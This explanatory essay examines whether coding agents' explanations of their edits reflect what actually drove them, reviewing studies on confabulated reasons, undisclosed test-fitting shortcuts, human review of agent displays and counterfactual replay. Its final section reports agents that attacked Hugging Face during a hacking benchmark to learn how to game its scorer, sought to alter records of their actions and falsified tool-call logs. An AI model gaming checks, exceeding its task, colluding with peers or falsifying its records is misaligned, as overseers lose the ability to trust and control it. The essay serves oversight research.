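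Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models. Each model read two responses, chose one and gave its reasons. The experimenter then replied as if the model had chosen the other, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. The model could correct the mistake, or accept it and defend the response it had rejected. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called Response A unhelpful and repetitive, then said it was focused, clear and relevant.

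Two further conditions help explain why models accept such a claim. In one, the model's first answer contained only a label such as "B", with no reasoning. In the other, the experimenter correctly named the model's choice but explicitly pressured it to change its answer.

| Condition | How often models gave up their original choice |
|---|---|
| Calm false claim, with the model's reasoning in the conversation | At most 1.5% for nine models, and 4.1% to 33.0% for the other six |
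| Calm false claim, with only the label in the conversation | Significantly more often for four of the 15 models; DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7% |
| Correct claim, with pressure to change | A median of 91.4% across 13 models |

Without its earlier reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false account of its own choice about half the time, even though the label it had chosen was still in the conversation. A model may therefore rely heavily on its earlier reasoning to correct such a mistake, although six other models almost always did so without theirs.

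The pressure condition measures deference. Models that had corrected a calm false claim could evidently find their original choice in the conversation, but nearly all of them abandoned it when the user pressured them. The calm condition is harder to interpret because a model that accepts a false claim may have missed the contradiction, or noticed it and gone along with the user. Wu treats acceptance as a failure of self-monitoring, but the experiment can't rule out mild deference, since even a calm claim comes from the user.

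Both failures could affect an agent's answers about code. An agent might explain someone else's edit without noticing that the developer has wrongly attributed it to the agent. Or it might know why it chose the cap and still agree when the developer insists on another reason. "You capped it because of the pricing policy, didn't you?" invites such agreement, unlike "Where did 0.5 come from?"

### Words the model didn't write

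A model's failure to recognize a change is easier to study when no user makes a claim about the change. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered the output of 19 open-weight models as they answered simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", the software replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word.

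The experiment measured the models' reaction in two ways. One was surprisal, which is higher when the model gave the next token a lower probability:

s = −ln p(next token | all the text before it).

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of about 3.0. For all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in a normal answer. The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of their replies, depending on the model, but stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies.

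Models that mentioned the odd word usually made up an innocent cause. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had inserted "scarf" to be playful. Qwen2.5-72B apologized for "Rowboat" and wrote that it had meant "That's all!" Another model attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. Cetoli concludes that models register the interference internally but can't describe it.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because a strange word makes the following words harder to predict no matter who wrote it. Higher surprisal therefore doesn't show that a model detected tampering. Nobody asked the models whether someone had changed their text, and a typo is a far more common cause of an odd word. The software also kept replacing "the" while the models tried to comment, which made it harder for them to write a clear explanation. All the models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so larger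 ones may do better.

The invented motives are still informative because the experiment shows they were false. Gemma did not choose "scarf" for any reason, playful or otherwise. It explained the word's presence in its output by making up an intention that would account for it, though no user pressed it to.

Something similar could happen to a coding agent when a colleague or an automatic formatter changes a file during a session. If a colleague lowers the cap from 0.5 to 0.4 and the developer asks the agent why it chose 0.4, the agent may defend the number. Its original 0.5 would be in the tool-call log, and Claude Code adds a note to the prompt when a file changes on disk. Neither Wu nor Cetoli tested code, so we don't know how often agents would use that information.

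### Self-criticism after the answer is known

An explanation that admits a fault can be especially convincing. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee then revealed the correct answers and asked the models what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet in the basic version of the task, it had the lowest accuracy of the six models, at 23%, and the highest average confidence, at 88%.

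DeepSeek V4's diagnosis of its error may have been right. The 17-year-old had written the most formal text, and the weaker models usually attributed it to an adult, as a stereotype would predict. But DeepSeek V4 gave the diagnosis after seeing the answers, so it could have inferred from them what kind of mistake would fit. Three texts on one topic are too few to show how common this is. The result suggests that developers shouldn't treat a candid account of an error as proof that the model had access to its cause.

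### When explanations help predict behaviour

These experiments show that a model can explain a choice without access to what produced it, but not that explanations are usually worthless. In February 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied its prediction-based definition of faithfulness to 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families.

The researchers took yes-or-no questions from seven data sets, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics has heart disease. A model answered a question and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to predict the first model's answer to a similar question in which one or two characteristics were different. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers called the improvement normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

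NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

The division expresses the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. For Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%. This removed 7.4 of the 26 percentage points of error, for an NSG of about 28%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative value would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

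All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11% to 37%. Some of this gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that a small change in the question would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it.

The researchers tested whether a model's own explanation helps a predictor more than a general explanation of the topic would. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Even the Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning trace, showed this advantage. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

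A model's own explanations have a small advantage. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. In every family, another model's explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain from the model's own. A model given only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what made the explanations useful. The rest could also come from information about the explaining model's general habits rather than about how it produced a particular answer.

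In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

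The models in this study gave their answer and explanation in random order, so some explanations came before the answer and could have influenced it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared explanations written after the answer with step-by-step reasoning written before it, using general-knowledge questions and older models such as GPT-4. Both kinds helped other language models predict the answers to follow-up questions by about the same amount. For the weaker of two predictors, accuracy rose by 31.5 points with later explanations and 30.2 with step-by-step reasoning, and for the stronger one by 15.6 and 14.9.

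Hong and Roth also tested people. Participants saw a question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They then predicted how the robot would answer the follow-up, rather than giving their own view. The test used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanation, and the reasons they wrote down suggest that they used the explanation.

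### Why a good prediction may not identify the cause

An explanation can improve predictions without naming the cause, which matters most when someone asks about a single edit. Suppose an agent working on 100 shop repositories always caps discounts at half the price unless a test requires another total, and only five of the repositories have such a test. The explanation "I cap discounts at half because that is a common limit" would correctly predict the cap in 95 repositories, but in the other five it would leave out the test that drove the edit. NSG averages over many cases, so it can be high even when explanations fail in the few cases where something unusual drove the output, which are often the ones a developer asks about.

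The studies also used questions with two possible answers, whereas a patch involves many decisions, and an explanation may help predict some of them and not others. Explanations still contain real information on average, so someone who wants to anticipate an agent's behaviour is better off reading them than ignoring them. But a developer can't tell from this average whether the answer to a particular question, such as "Why did you cap discounts at 0.5?", is correct.

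### Agents that audit their own patches

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, asked the models behind coding agents to justify real edits and checked their answers. They studied patches that solved their tasks, written by 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the block might be unneeded. Because tests miss some useful behaviour, the researchers also compared how the program behaved with and without the block. They counted the block as needed if removing it undid something that the human developer's patch also did.

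In the audit, 17 of the models had to justify every block in a finished patch and drop any they could not justify. Across 6,345 patches, they dropped 1,238 blocks, or 9.0%. About 810 of those were unneeded (a precision of 65.7%), and the other 420 or so were needed. The models found only 35.5% of the roughly 2,300 unneeded blocks (the recall). The removals broke 1.8% of the patches.

The models can therefore partly identify which parts of a patch are necessary, since random removal would have been much less precise. But they kept nearly two thirds of the unneeded blocks after being told to drop whatever they could not justify. Across all the patches, Goel and colleagues traced 83% of the unneeded code to steps where the agent was writing its fix, so little of it was leftover debugging code. An automatic method that removed blocks and reran the existing tests found more of the unneeded code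 (67.3%) on the smaller set of patches where it could run, but it was less precise (46.3%) and broke more patches.

The audit measures how well an agent knows which of its changes were necessary, which is different from knowing why it made them. An agent may have had a clear reason for adding an unneeded check, such as a mistaken belief that a value could be empty, and it may have written a necessary line out of habit. A model that had never seen the run could do well on the same audit from the task and the diff alone, without knowing what drove the edits.

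In the discount example, removing the cap makes the test fail, so an agent that keeps the cap passes the audit whether it cites the test or the nonexistent business rule as its reason.

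## What an operator can conclude from a display, and how to test a stated reason

An operator who reads that "the business rule caps discounts at 50%" may want to know what the agent did to the code, whether a 50% cap is right for the shop, or what led the agent to write it. The table shows what each kind of text can establish on its own, with the tool-call log and the diff included for comparison.

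| Text | What the agent did | Whether the change is right | What drove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | Yes, unless the agent has tampered with it | Only as far as any test results in it go | Can rule out a source the agent never encountered |
| Diff | Yes, for changes to the code | No, though a reviewer can compare it with the requirements | May contain clues, such as a number that fits a test |
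| Raw reasoning trace | No, the log has to confirm it | No, though it contains claims a reviewer can check | Some evidence for a cause it names, little against one it omits |
| Reasoning summary | No | No | The same, but weaker, because the summarizer may have dropped or added a reason |
| Running commentary | No, it often announces plans | No | Some evidence, if the agent wrote it before the edit |
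| Completion report or pull-request description | No, the log or diff has to confirm it | No | Little, except where it admits to a shortcut |
| Answer to a later question | No | No | Some evidence if the trace is still in the conversation, otherwise little |
| Reconstruction by another tool | No | No | Possible causes to test |

None of these texts can show that a change is right, because that depends on what the shop needs. Only the log can rule out a source. If no pricing policy appears in the prompt or in any tool result, the agent can't have read one during the run, and the business rule must be a guess, an inference or something the model learned in training. The search has to cover the whole prompt, including instruction files the harness adds, and the files the agent opened.

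### What silence is worth

An admission is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits and takes a shortcut, such as fitting the code to a test, in 20% of them. Suppose also that it never admits to a shortcut it didn't take. How strong its silence is as evidence then depends on how often it admits to the shortcuts it did take.

| | Disclosure rate of 25% | Disclosure rate of 90% |
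|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, admitted | 50 | 180 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 150 | 20 |
| No shortcut, none mentioned | 800 | 800 |
| Share of silent edits that a shortcut drove | 150 ÷ 950 = 15.8% | 20 ÷ 820 = 2.4% |

In general, if p is the share of edits that a shortcut drives and d is the disclosure rate,

P(shortcut | silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Before reading anything, the operator should put the chance of a shortcut at 20%. If the agent discloses 25% of its shortcuts, a report that mentions none lowers the chance only to 15.8%, so the operator learns very little from it. An admission raises the chance to 100% at either disclosure rate.

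The risk grows with the number of edits in a patch. At the lower disclosure rate, a patch with ten such edits, all silent and independent of one another, has an 82% chance of containing at least one that was driven by a shortcut. At the higher rate, the chance is 22%.

Operators rarely know the disclosure rate for their own agent and kind of task. Measured rates range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the model and the cue, and agents tend to disclose less in completion reports than in traces. Unless someone has measured the same model on similar edits, it is safer to assume a low rate and treat an agent's failure to mention an influence as almost no evidence that the influence was absent.

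The result also depends on the assumption about false admissions. If the agent falsely admits to a shortcut in 5% of the 800 other edits, it makes 40 false admissions. At a disclosure rate of 25%, it also makes 50 true ones, so only 56% of the 90 admissions are true. False admissions are probably rare when an agent volunteers them, since it has little reason to invent a fault. They may be much more common after a question such as "You just fitted this to the test, didn't you?", because the models in Wu's experiment readily gave way under pressure.

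### What readers do with a display

All this assumes that someone reads the text carefully. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 12 used agents daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they reviewed finished work, they used four rules of thumb:

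- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed rationales, summaries and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the language or library themselves.

The plan is a poor substitute for the log because agents sometimes depart from their plans, as they did in some of the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. Skimming rationales can catch an edit that departs from its stated reason. One developer described comparing the agent's work with the reasoning before it and the summary after it, to see that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can't catch a false reason that fits the edit, such as the business rule given for the cap.

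Another developer estimated that agents were wrong about why they had done something 10% of the time, and said they sounded very confident regardless. This is one person's impression, and it can include only the errors the developer noticed.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a software company in the Philippines each use the coding agent Cline to write a script that found a particular Excel workbook and copied data from it. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years. All four were attentive while the agent was planning, but two looked away while it wrote and ran the code. In a survey afterwards, which they answered without access to the editor, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

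Four people and one small task are too little evidence to show how common this is, and few engineers need to remember how many functions a script has. It is more informative that the four people judged whether the work was finished mainly by the spreadsheet. One asked for changes because he saw inconsistencies in the output, but a false reason for working code causes no such inconsistencies.

### A better display and more confidence

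Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display would help people find errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

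In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge finished answers. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A plausible stated reason for an edit could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

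For the third study, the researchers expanded the agent's usual display with a checklist of requirements, a list of assumptions and links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the usual display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
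| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 48 judgments with each display, and 35 were correct with the usual display against 37 with the new one. The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The difference came from right answers, which they rejected twice with the usual display and never with the new one. They therefore found no more errors with the new display, but they became more confident about the errors they missed.

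The study is too small to show that such displays generally make people overconfident. The confidence intervals for the overall changes in accuracy and confidence both include zero. The interval for confidence in wrongly accepted answers barely excludes zero, at 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations. The tasks also involved web searches rather than code.

None of these studies tested whether readers notice a false reason, but the design of *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) could be adapted to do so. Participants worked on Python tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the checks, or code that visibly failed. An experimenter could instead keep the code correct, vary only the explanation, and ask participants what the agent would do if the test expected a different total. Those who believed the business-rule explanation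 would predict the same code.

### Linking claims to actions

Operators can check many claims without knowing what drove an edit. The simplest method is to link each claim in the agent's report to a tool call. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich settled 45.2% of the claims they checked with rules. For example, they linked a claim that named a file to the first log entry with that name in its target, and they accepted a claim such as "I did not modify the config" if no log entry involved that file. A language model judged nearly all the rest.

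An operator can trust the model's rejections more than its acceptances. In the hand check that it failed, the model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. When it rejected a claim, the human coder agreed in 26 of 33 cases. The sample was deliberately balanced across the model's verdicts, so these rates may not hold for claims in general. Even so, an operator who uses a model to check claims should look at the log when the model rejects one and still treat accepted claims as unchecked.

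Software can make the comparison easier. For example, the tool described in *HANSEL* (2026) shows people interactive evidence for a web agent's answer alongside the agent's steps. For a coding agent, similar evidence can confirm that the agent ran the tests or opened a file, but not that the file's contents affected the edit.

### Explanations that a computer can run

Another kind of check turns an explanation of a bug into a test. Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, describe a system that takes a written issue and the faulty program and produces three conditions:

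- The input condition specifies which inputs trigger the bug.
- The infection condition describes the incorrect state inside the program.
- The output condition describes the visible symptom.

The system combines the input and output conditions in a property-based test, which tries many generated inputs instead of a few that a programmer chose. For an input condition I, program P and output condition O, the test checks {I} P {O}, which means that whenever P starts from an input that satisfies I and finishes, the result satisfies O. The system also checks whether the infection condition holds while the program runs.

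One of the bugs was in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy returned an expression such as f(g(2)) unevaluated when it should have given 16. The system generated a test that tried many integers in place of 2. It also found that the failure occurred when a function's argument was itself a function, and linked this condition to two lines of the library's code.

In Kang and colleagues' evaluation, 85.7% of the input conditions, 79.7% of the infection conditions and 79.0% of the output conditions were accurate. On patches written by coding agents, the tests rejected 123% more incorrect patches than the best existing method. The test results are useful evidence about whether a patch works, but a failed test may also mean that the explanation is wrong, because about a fifth of the output conditions were inaccurate.

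For the discount example, a property-based test might require the total to be half the price whenever the discount exceeds 0.5, so a price of 200 and a discount of 0.7 should give 100. A patch that always returned 50 would fail, while the agent's cap would pass. But the system would have had to guess this property from a single test, so a pass wouldn't show that the shop wants a cap. Nor would it reveal the agent's reason, because the cap would pass whether the 0.5 came from a policy, the test or a habit.

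### Counterfactual replay

To find out what drove the cap, the operator can run the agent again with one thing changed. This requires no access to the model's weights or reasoning trace, so it also works with commercial agents.

1. Choose the part of the edit to explain, here the number in the cap, and write down what each explanation predicts. If a fixed 50% rule drove the number, the cap should stay at 0.5 whatever total the test expects. If the test drove it, the cap should change with the test.
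2. Restore the repository and the instructions to their state before the original run, and use the same versions of the model and harness with the same settings.
3. Make a copy with one change. Here the expected total becomes 40 instead of 50, which requires a cap of 0.6, since 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40.
4. Run the agent 20 times on each version from the beginning, without mentioning the experiment.
5. Record the cap in the code and the reason in the completion report, using scoring rules written beforehand.

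The unchanged version is necessary because the original run is only one sample of what the agent might do. The agent receives no hint about what the operator suspects, whereas in the replays by Wang and colleagues it received a correction that told it what was wrong.

Suppose the 40 runs give these invented results.

| | Test expects 50 | Test expects 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.5 | 18 | 1 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0 | 17 |
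| Another fix | 2 | 2 |
| Report cites a business rule with a 50% limit | 14 | 0 |
| Report cites a business rule with a 60% limit | 0 | 13 |
| Report says the number came from the test | 3 | 4 |
| Report gives another reason or none | 3 | 3 |

When the test changes, the cap and the "business rule" both change with it. A real rule wouldn't change from 50% to 60% because someone edited a test, so the agent is taking a number that fits the test and presenting it as company policy. If the four reports that attribute the cap to the test all come from the 17 runs with a cap of 0.6, the disclosure rate is 4 ÷ 17, or 24%.

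If the cap stayed at 0.5 in most runs even though the changed test then failed, the operator should look for a learned convention or another file that contains the number. If the cap moved to 0.6 but the reports still cited a 50% rule, the reports would be wrong about the code as well as the cause. The operator could also run a third version with an irrelevant change, such as a different customer name in the test. If that also altered the cap, the agent would be reacting to small changes in general, and the new expected total might not be responsible.

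### Random variation and cost

One replay of each version would prove little. If an agent wrote a cap of 0.5 in 60% of runs whatever the test expected, then 48% of the time one run in a pair would have that cap and the other wouldn't.

With 20 runs per version, the margin of error on the difference between them can reach 31 percentage points. The 85-point difference in the invented results is far larger than that. But if the agent wrote the 0.5 cap in 12 runs of one version and 9 of the other, the operator couldn't tell whether the change had any effect. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 runs of each version.

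If one run costs $3 and takes 20 minutes, the basic experiment costs $120 and takes 13 hours of the agent's time, while the more precise one costs over $1,100. Few operators would spend that much on a single line of code. The experiment may be worth running for an edit that caused a serious fault, or when a company is deciding how far to trust a new agent with a class of tasks.

Starting the replays just before the edit takes less computation, but it works only if the agent hasn't yet seen what the operator changes. If the conversation already contains "The test wants 50", changing the test file makes it contradict the conversation. The operator then learns how the agent handles the contradiction, but may not learn where the number came from.

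### Two causes, and the run that already happened

The 40 runs don't fully establish where the original 0.5 came from, because the agent might have written it from a learned convention, seen the test pass and never worked anything out from the expected total. When the test expects a total of 40, the conventional number fails, and the agent has to find another.

To check whether the habit is sufficient, the operator can run the agent with the test deleted, with an instruction not to assume any customary limit, with both changes, and with neither. Suppose the agent writes a 0.5 cap in 18 of 20 runs with neither change, 15 of 20 with only the test deleted, 17 of 20 with only the instruction, and 2 of 20 with both. Then either the test or the habit would usually have been enough to produce the cap. The instruction is an imperfect way to remove the habit because it may also make the agent more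 cautious about adding any cap.

Even a large and careful experiment shows only what the agent tends to do, and the operator may want to know why it wrote this cap on Monday. An agent that takes the number from the test in 19 runs out of 20 may have taken it from somewhere else in the original run. The operator can combine the replays with evidence from that run. If Monday's log shows that the agent read the test just before the edit, and its reasoning summary mentions the expected total, the test is a more likely cause than the replays alone suggest. If the log shows that the agent wrote the cap before it opened the test, the replays are a poor guide to Monday's run.

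Providers can also make replays impossible by withdrawing or changing a model. An organization that expects to investigate its agents' edits should therefore record the model version, the full prompt and the state of the repository for each run.

### Inferring a motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the three couldn't rerun it and had to use the records to infer what drove its behaviour.

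METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than for its answer keys. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were already very confident of this, so correct solutions would have been of little use to them. According to METR, they were trying to learn how to make the scorer pass them anyway.

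The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents' reason was therefore based on a mistake, but it could still have driven what they did. Similarly, an agent that misreads a comment about a "50% off week" can give a reason that is wrong about the shop but still reflects what drove its change.

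METR had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, which is far better evidence than a completion report. The investigators could compare the agents' private reasoning with what they told and asked one another to work on in the messages. METR also found that many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. That makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning to mislead someone.

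The number of transcripts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. About 1,200 agents used the same message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If one agent posted a reason and hundreds of others repeated it in their reasoning, their transcripts wouldn't be independent accounts.

It is also harder to explain why individual agents joined in. METR reports that they recognized the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher suggested that their training might explain this, since it had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, but investigating that was outside METR's remit. A habit from training could produce both the decision to join and the stated wish to help, so the reasoning alone wouldn't show whether the wish affected the decision.

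The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read them. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. They made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocuous commit message, and the analysis agent's account didn't make the deception clear. METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable, and it can't rule out that the analysis agents lied.

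The action records were also imperfect. Many transcripts were missing small parts, and at least 96 (about 7%) contained tool calls that agents had falsified. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR acknowledges that it may have missed more extensive falsification. A tool-call log is independent of the agent only if the agent can't interfere with the software that runs its commands.
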